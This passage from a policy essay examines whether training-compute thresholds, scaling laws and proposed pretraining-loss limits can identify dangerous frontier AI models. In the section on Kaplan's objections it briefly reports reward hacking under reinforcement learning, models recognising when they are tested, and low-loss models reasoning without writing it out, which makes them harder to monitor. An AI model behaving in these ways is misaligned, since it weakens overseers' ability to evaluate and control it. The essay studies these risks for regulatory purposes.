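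Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would bring in large numbers of older models and might still miss the new ones that matter. They also want the number of models to be small enough for a regulator to examine. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ran from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for an agency to plan its hiring around. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

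Heim and Koessler read the EU law in much the same way. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and names no date, so they infer that the legislators meant whichever models lead at the time. This reading is reasonable, but the law is less consistent, because one sentence of Article 51 contains a reason for each of the three aims. It tells the Commission to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that it reflects the state of the art. Reflecting the state of the art means following the leaders. Algorithmic improvements matter most to someone tracking a fixed capability. Cheaper hardware, as Heim and Koessler point out, changes who can afford a run but not what the run produces.

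Hooker would also target the leading models, by replacing the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to catch the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index of several measures. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income and so moves with incomes. Hooker and Erben and colleagues therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Both reject a permanent threshold and want scrutiny of models that stand out from other models of their time.

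They still differ in two ways. First, a percentage gives a steady workload only if the number of models is steady. With 200 models a year, 5 to 10 percent is 10 to 20 models, the group that Erben and colleagues recommend, but with 2,000 models it is 100 to 200. Second, an index would probably rank models better than compute does, but if it includes test results, a developer can't know a model's place in it until training is over. Training compute can be known beforehand, which is why Heim and Koessler insist on it for the first step.

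How well compute ranks models by capability is an empirical question, and some counterexamples are weaker than others. Hooker notes that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scores well below Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, and that Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But these comparisons set newer models against older ones, so they show that a fixed threshold becomes outdated and are weak evidence of how well compute ranks models at any one date. They also compare parameter counts rather than compute. Training compute depends on both parameters and the amount of training data (C = 6ND), so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a much larger one.

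OpenAI's o1-mini is a harder case. It was released in September 2024 alongside o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that o1-mini was far smaller than o1 but could outperform many leading models of the time in coding and mathematics. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same two fields. In these fields at least, ranking models of the same period by training compute would have put them in the wrong order of capability. However, any list of the largest training runs would have included one of OpenAI's, so a regulator following the leaders would already have been talking to the company, but about a larger model.

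The ranking also depends on how fast methods spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that nearly all the other leading companies, including Google and DeepSeek, copied the o1 approach after its release. When other companies copy a method, all the models improve together and their ranking largely follows compute again. A method that one company kept secret for two years would disrupt the ranking far more, even if it improved models no more than o1's did.

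Erben and colleagues say their approach would fail entirely if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with additional training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while compute stayed flat, and lowering the threshold would overwhelm the regulator without singling out the leaders. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, since the largest training runs were still growing. Ball and Ramakrishnan, also writing in 2025, thought inference compute and reasoning techniques were likely to contribute as much to leading models as training compute did. Both views can be right if the companies with the largest training runs also lead in these other sources of capability.

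Erben and colleagues are less convincing on inference. They leave it out because they expect it to happen downstream, after the developer has finished. But OpenAI built o1 to use more compute when answering and marketed it that way, so the developer made the choice to use more inference compute.

Their study replies to Hooker point by point. It agrees with Heim and Koessler, but that agreement should not count as independent support because Lennart Heim is an author of both papers.

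### Compute as a way to find the big spenders

Dean Ball accepted compute thresholds for one limited purpose in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his AI policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in autumn 2024. He thought the American order was basically intended to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their models and safety plans, and that a compute threshold was fine for that temporary need.

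He saw a dilemma for any rule that lasts longer or imposes real costs. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers startups, and the legislature has to raise it to exempt them. But developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so raising the threshold also exempts capable small models. He pointed out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

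The dilemma arises from using one number for two purposes. A legislature that wanted only to cover big spenders could raise the threshold as prices fell, without worrying about small models. A later version of SB 1047 did something close to this by adding a condition that a model's computing cost more than $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler give, that sum bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy twice as many about two years later. As prices fall, the dollar condition raises the effective threshold without new legislation.

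A model's cost is harder to measure than its compute, though. Erben and colleagues find no standard answer to whether it should include salaries and experiments. They also see little benefit in a cost threshold. That judgment follows from their aim of identifying the leading models, since converting compute into dollars doesn't help a regulator do that. The conversion helps a good deal if the regulator wants to spare small companies.

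### Why a threshold may need to go both up and down

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch a fixed capability. Heim and Koessler treat the fall in K as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the danger of a given capability also changes. If society adapts quickly enough, the threshold can stay where it is or rise. But attackers may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and institutions may fail to keep up.

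Experience with the models is another reason to raise the threshold. Regulators impose duties partly because they don't know what a new model can do. If models just above the threshold keep proving harmless in evaluations, there is little point in evaluating more models of that size. Heim and Koessler expect this kind of learning to raise a precautionary threshold over time.

The regulator's staffing also limits how it can revise a threshold. Suppose an agency can properly examine 20 models a year, and 20 models currently exceed the threshold. As algorithms improve, the agency lowers the threshold to keep catching models with the same dangerous capability. It then has more models to examine, both because the threshold is lower and because more companies can afford to cross it. It can examine each model less carefully, or raise the threshold again and leave some models with the dangerous capability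 unexamined. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises a threshold to save effort accepts more risk for society.

Better knowledge of scaling would not remove this conflict. The agency would know how many dangerous models it was missing, but it would still need a larger budget or have to tolerate the risk.

Examining only the leading models eases the staffing problem, but a model that was among the top 20 two years ago drops out of scrutiny even though it is as capable as before, and smaller developers can soon build others like it. This is acceptable if examining the leading models has taught people how to deal with the capability by the time it spreads. Erben and colleagues want regulators to handle the spread mainly through other legal mechanisms, which must exist for the approach to work, and to lower the threshold only as a last resort. Their position isn't entirely settled,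 since they also answer Hooker's point about better data by saying that threshold adjustments should reflect such improvements.

### What a second criterion changes

A law can join a compute threshold to another criterion with "or", to cover models that the threshold misses, or with "and", to exempt models or companies that the threshold would cover unnecessarily.

In the EU, a model can be covered either because it exceeds the compute threshold or because the Commission designates it. The Commission designates models below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues note that a scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that no numerical threshold covers. Erben and colleagues rely heavily on designation in their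 reply to Hooker. They argue that if a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it and leave the threshold alone. The compute threshold then needs to cover only the models that deserve automatic attention.

The arrangement works only if somebody notices the small model. Its developer may have no duty to evaluate it for systemic risk, and benchmark results don't exist until after training. Designation can cover a model the threshold misses, but usually after the model has been built and perhaps after people have started using it.

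The provider's right to rebut the presumption deals with the opposite mistake, where a model is presumed to have capabilities it lacks, so the mistake need not burden the provider for long. The right is less useful early in development because, as Erben and colleagues observe, the model may not exist yet when the provider has to notify the Commission. The provider can argue from the planned model's resemblance to earlier ones but has no test results to show.

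California, New York and Illinois apply their heavier duties only to developers that meet both the compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. Small companies are therefore spared those duties by the revenue test rather than the compute threshold. As compute gets cheaper, more startups will train models with over 10^26 operations, but they will face only the lighter duties, so the legislatures have less reason to raise the threshold. Adding a revenue test can't extend the duties to capable models below 10^26, so these laws still depend entirely on compute to identify dangerous models.

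Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general AI models. The rules would apply to everything the company does, including small models such as o1-mini. They would also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or hundreds of small models working together. If this approach used compute at all, compute would only need to indicate roughly who the major developers are.

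Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need revision much less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It is plausible that the list of companies changes slowly, but less plausible that their budgets do. Compute in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown by less than 50% a year, so the cost of those runs has more than doubled annually. A fixed threshold of $1 billion would also become outdated, although a company spending $10 billion would still be correctly covered.

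They also argue that compute is hard to define. Should it include a failed run that the developer restarts, or the operations of a model that keeps learning after release? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient architecture, should a small model built on it be regulated too? These are fair questions, but a spending test also raises some. Although spending appears in company accounts, their sample definition depends on whether the company aims at reasoning comparable to a typical person's, which lawyers could dispute for a long time.

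The more serious objection to entity-based rules concerns developers that build powerful models cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues warn against ordinary measures of company size because small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can develop influential and possibly risky models. Such measures can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would exclude those companies but still miss small developers that build powerful models cheaply, just as a compute threshold misses powerful models trained with little compute.

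Reach, meaning how many people or businesses use a model, covers harms that depend less on capability. A mediocre model can do great damage if thousands of companies depend on it and it fails everywhere at once. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Joint Research Centre's collection includes a separate study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users with compute to identify both the most widely used models and those likely to be the most capable. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, placing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users. But unlike a platform, which gains users gradually, a new AI model can reach millions of its developer's existing customers on the day of release.

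## Training experiments: how stable the link between compute and loss is

Researchers test how compute affects loss, the first step in the chain from compute to risk, by holding the training method fixed and varying only the number of parameters and the amount of text. The two best-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, both found that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but they differ on how far it falls and how developers should divide compute between parameters and text. A third team later found a mistake in the 2022 study's formula.

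### Three fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), working mainly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. For runs that used compute efficiently, they found

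L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Under this formula, ten times the compute always cuts the loss by 11 percent. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network, such as its depth and width, made little difference.

The formula can't hold forever, because its predicted loss falls toward zero and text can't be predicted perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out and estimated where the trend would have to end. An efficient training run uses a limited amount of text, and a separate fit gave the lowest loss that this amount allows. At around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the compute trend starts to predict a loss below that minimum. Kaplan and colleagues therefore published the best-known scaling law with a warning that it would probably fail below the compute thresholds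 that legislators later chose.

The 2020 study also advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, it recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and using only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 roughly followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, overturned the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First they followed models of fixed size through training and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Finally they fitted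 a formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too few tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

All three methods suggested increasing model size and training text at about the same rate, so ten times the compute would mean roughly three times as much of each. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. A compute threshold would have treated the two models the same, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, over 7 points more than Gopher.

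Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their advice and the 2020 team's to how the earlier team had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found other causes. The earlier team had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, had warmed up small models for too long, and had not tuned the training settings to each model's size. Correcting these flaws produced the 2022 advice. The results followed a power law even with the flaws, but the exponents were different.

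Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) then checked the third of Hoffmann's methods in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed the data for about 240 training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original values fitted the reconstructed data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify them, when they had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind team traced the fault to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

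L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It agrees with the other two methods and with the rule of thumb that developers took from Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per parameter.

### What the fits predict at the legal thresholds

If a developer follows that rule, D = 20N, and since C = 6ND, compute is 120N². A run of 10^25 FLOP then trains a model with 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Under the original fit, its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.110, or about 1.851. The other figures come from the same calculation.

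| Training run | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (289 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens) | 1.851 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 FLOP (913 billion parameters, 18.3 trillion tokens) | 1.804 | 1.880 |
| Fall in loss from ten times the compute | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The two fits come from much the same experiments, yet their predicted losses at 10^25 FLOP differ by 0.061, more than the reduction either predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. Under the corrected fit, a developer would need about 3 × 10^27 FLOP to reach the loss that the original fit predicts at 10^25. A regulator setting a compute threshold to match a particular loss could therefore have been wrong by a factor of 300 because of a fault in a fitting routine. Both figures are also extrapolations, since 10^25 FLOP is more than 3,000 times the largest of the nine budgets.

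The ordering of models by loss is much more stable. In both formulas, loss falls whenever N or D rises, so among models with the same ratio of text to parameters, the one with more compute always has the lower loss. Even if the 10^26 run is badly balanced, with just one token per parameter (about Gopher's ratio), its loss is 1.832 under the original fit and 1.888 under the corrected one, in each case lower than that of the well-balanced 10^25 run.

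When models are close in compute, the two fits can rank them differently. For two models trained with 10^25 FLOP, one with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 100, the original fit predicts a loss 0.006 lower for the 100-token model, while the corrected fit predicts a loss 0.005 higher. Under the original fit, the 100-token model would still have the lower loss with 10% less compute. The correction therefore matters to anyone choosing how to train a model and to a regulator trying to identify a fixed level of loss, but hardly at all to a regulator who wants to separate models that differ tenfold in compute.

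Extrapolating loss from compute works well when a developer fits the curve to its own methods. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the link between compute and loss held at the scale that the thresholds cover.

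The shape of the curve under a fixed training method belongs near Galileo's law of free fall on Mitchell's continuum. The constants are much less stable, because they change with the text, the architecture and the training settings. Developers alter all of these from one model to the next, whereas nobody can alter the mass of the Earth, on which Galileo's law depends.

### Why loss follows a power law

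Whether the curve will continue depends on why it exists. One family of theories traces it to the statistics of the data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the simplest version in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or knowing a country's capital, and that a model learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the kth most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to

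k^−(1+α)

This pattern falls steeply, like that of word frequencies, where a few words account for much of any text and most are rare. A model that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors on all the rarer ones. Adding up the rarer skills' shares gives a remaining loss proportional to n^−α. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, loss falls as a power of model size.

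An earlier geometric theory by Sharma and Kaplan, from 2020, treats the data as points on a surface with d dimensions, which the network approximates piece by piece. More parameters allow smaller pieces, and the theory predicts a scaling exponent of about 4/d. Loss therefore falls more slowly with added parameters when the data vary in more independent ways.

Both theories can be made to fit almost any exponent, because skills and dimensions are hard to count in real text. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context. From these measurements they predicted how loss would fall with more text, without adjusting anything to match the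 training results, and the prediction agreed with experiments. The experiments used far smaller models and collections of text than those at the frontier.

If the training data explain the scaling law, it could fail in several ways. The supply of rarer and rarer skills could run out, and the curve would flatten or drop. Developers could also run out of new text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that repeating the same text up to four times worked almost as well as new text, but that further repetition helped less and less and eventually not at all. Finally, developers could change the mix of data. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that choosing training examples well can make error fall faster than a power law, at least for image recognition. This should worry a regulator most, because a given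 amount of compute would then produce a better model than the curve predicted, and every leading developer already works on data selection.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer a rival explanation in which the data matter less. A language model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. The average interference, and with it the loss, falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. If depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, which gives an exponent of about one third, close to the fitted values of α. They find the same behaviour across a broad range of data statistics. If they are right, the law should hold if the training text changes but could fail if someone found a better way to pack concepts into a network.

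Both explanations may be partly true, and researchers haven't yet settled which matters more at large scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging that could answer such questions. It lists neural scaling laws beside the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm as simple empirical regularities discovered before anyone could fully explain them. Researchers also have an advantage over early physicists because they can record every parameter and every step of training.

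The comparison is good, but it is less useful to legislators than it first appears. Boyle's law fails at high pressure. Simon and colleagues expect the new theory to have limits too, and they want it to be explicit about them. They also list predicting scaling laws as an open problem. The theory they hope for would describe coarse averages such as loss, not whether a model can find a flaw in a hospital's software.

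### From loss to particular abilities

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute. This is testable, and would be false if loss stopped falling as compute increases. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong hypothesis, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model has no new ability, a supporter can always expect one from the next model.

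Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, since people care about loss only because of what it is supposed to indicate. The argument connecting the two is based on compression. To predict text it has never seen, a model must replace memorised examples with more general patterns, and some researchers infer that the best patterns amount to a simulation of the world that produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept some evidence for this, such as models that build an internal picture of the board when trained on Othello moves, but they find little work connecting it to scale. They also doubt that tests designed for humans measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think the tests measure something general. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust an IQ score for a language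 model.

Their criticism of the strong hypothesis is fair, given that they define it to include unpredictability. A compute threshold needs a claim between the two, that models above a stated loss can usually do a named task and models below it can't. This can be tested, and they recommend registering such predictions before training. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Its report on GPT-4 also described a reasoning task on which earlier models had become worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

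In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others it jumped, went up and then down, got worse with scale, or showed no clear trend. Minor changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely. The models were small by current standards, and some tasks may have been too hard for them to show any progress, so the share of predictable tasks could be higher among large models. Even so, a regulator concerned with one dangerous ability cannot know in advance whether it will improve predictably.

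The theory of separate skills suggests why loss can fall smoothly even when abilities appear suddenly. Loss is an average over every token, so thousands of small, sudden gains blend into a smooth curve, and a rare skill barely affects it. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a million, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.000002, about 1/16,000 of the drop the corrected fit predicts from a tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP. Detailed knowledge of how to culture a pathogen could easily be that rare in ordinary text.

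Loss can mislead even on a task it measures directly, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose one model answers 8 of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly and is 80 percent sure each time. Its average loss is 0.50. A second model gets 9 right but is 99.9 percent sure each time, including on the one it gets wrong. Its average loss is 0.69, so anyone ranking the two by loss would choose the less accurate model.

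The second International AI Safety Report describes current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems manage some very difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. A single number can't capture such a profile. The link from loss to average performance is probably about as stable as Mendel's law, in that it holds under conditions that developers can undo. The link from loss to one particular ability is less stable still. Better prediction helps with most tasks, so this link isn't an accident like the coins in Goodman's pocket, but it gives very little warning of when a given ability will arrive.

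### Limiting loss instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 1.91 has a perplexity of 6.8, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

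Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to AI's capability relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of having no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only when a developer proves its safeguards are good enough is still a limit, though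 its effectiveness depends on who judges the proof.

A limit based on loss avoids the least stable part of the link with compute. If a developer finds a better architecture, the model's loss falls and the limit reflects the improvement, while a count of operations would not change. This advantage is now large. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

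But loss would be less convenient for a regulator than compute, because measuring it requires access to the model before its later training and a text the model has not been trained on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores depend on the choice of test text and on how each company divides text into tokens, which makes them hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code.

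OpenAI's figures also show how abruptly the trend can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, plots the 13 models that OpenAI had disclosed. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Each new loss score does little to identify the abilities that come with it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This adds a range of loss to the strong scaling hypothesis, but does not specify which capabilities should appear in that range.

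The most detailed reply came from Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that both companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the effects of that later training. Kaplan made this point using OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 both report the numbers.

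| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Conversely, 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling several times faster since early 2026, but capability scores had not accelerated to match.

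Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Using 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss before the later training and its release date. The line explains 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A strict limit on loss would therefore have roughly halved the speed of progress, with a range from about a third to three quarters. Ivanov acknowledges that the pattern may not carry over to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into other kinds of training, which is a good reason to treat half as the most a limit could achieve.

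Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily manipulate the measure. Companies normally want good scores, but under a limit they would want a bad one, and a bad loss would do them almost no harm because customers never see it. 机器之心 lists several methods, including changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other objectives to the training, and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Making a model look worse on an index of useful tasks is harder, since the developer must either damage the product or lie.

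Developers can keep a model's loss high to disguise its capability. Loss predicts capability fairly well among models whose developers were trying to minimise it, and all the published curves come from such models. Nobody has evidence of how well it would predict capability if developers were trying to keep it high.

Third, a limit might push companies towards a more dangerous method. A company that can't improve its pre-training could take a smaller model and apply much more reinforcement learning, in which a single badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers intended. Anthropic tested four models from the same generation for misaligned behaviour, and 机器之心 reports that the scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model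 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. But OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, and Pachocki's, OpenAI, also compete with each other, and different limits would affect them differently, so neither is neutral about the trade-off.

The first two drawbacks are stronger than the third, and they count most against using loss as a cap. In Faisal's account, Kaplan says loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is very likely to be capable and deserves examination, but a high loss is little evidence that a model is weak, because later training may have made up the difference. Loss could therefore be one of several triggers joined by "or", as the European law joins its compute threshold to designation by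 the Commission. Kaplan similarly proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

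## Observational studies: how capability at a fixed amount of compute has changed

Scaling laws hold while a developer keeps the training method fixed, but developers often change their methods. To measure the effect, researchers compare models that many teams published over several years and estimate how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. This gain in algorithmic efficiency determines how fast K(t), the compute needed for a given capability, falls. By most estimates, K(t) fell two- to threefold a year in the years up to 2023. Estimates for more recent years tend to be higher and are much less certain.

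### Estimating efficiency from 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assembled results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using three standard collections of test text. They started from DeepMind's 2022 formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and replaced both with effective quantities that grow as methods improve:

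N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A model from a later year therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it has. Fitting the formula to the data gives the rates a and b. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. If better methods doubled both the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text every 16 months, they would double effective compute every 8 months.

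By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar median halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

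Over the same period, developers doubled the compute in their training runs about every six months. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in loss to this growth in scale and the rest to better methods. Up to 2023, then, compute was probably the main reason newer models were better.

Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Nobody trained a 2014 architecture with a 2023 compute budget, so its performance has to be estimated from the formula. Extrapolating the halving time gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

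### Whether the gains depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models and removed the improvements of the past decade one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the architecture that the transformer replaced, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

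Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold when Gundlach and colleagues compared them at a lower loss. They extrapolated the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
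|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 advice on dividing compute between parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The total works out at 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. This estimate is uncertain, since an earlier version of the same paper put the total at 6,930-fold. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in either slope would change the extrapolated total substantially.

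How the gains depend on scale matters more for thresholds than their exact total. If two changes produced most of the gain in eleven years, the average rate hides long periods of slow improvement and a few large jumps. In that case, a regulator could see K barely move for several years and then fall tenfold. The gains also went mainly to developers with large budgets. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, so applying the headline rate to very small training runs would wrongly suggest that they will soon match the frontier.

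The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A rate measured from 2012 is therefore a poor guide for a regulator who wants to know how much compute someone would need to reproduce a recent model's abilities.

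### Estimates based on benchmarks

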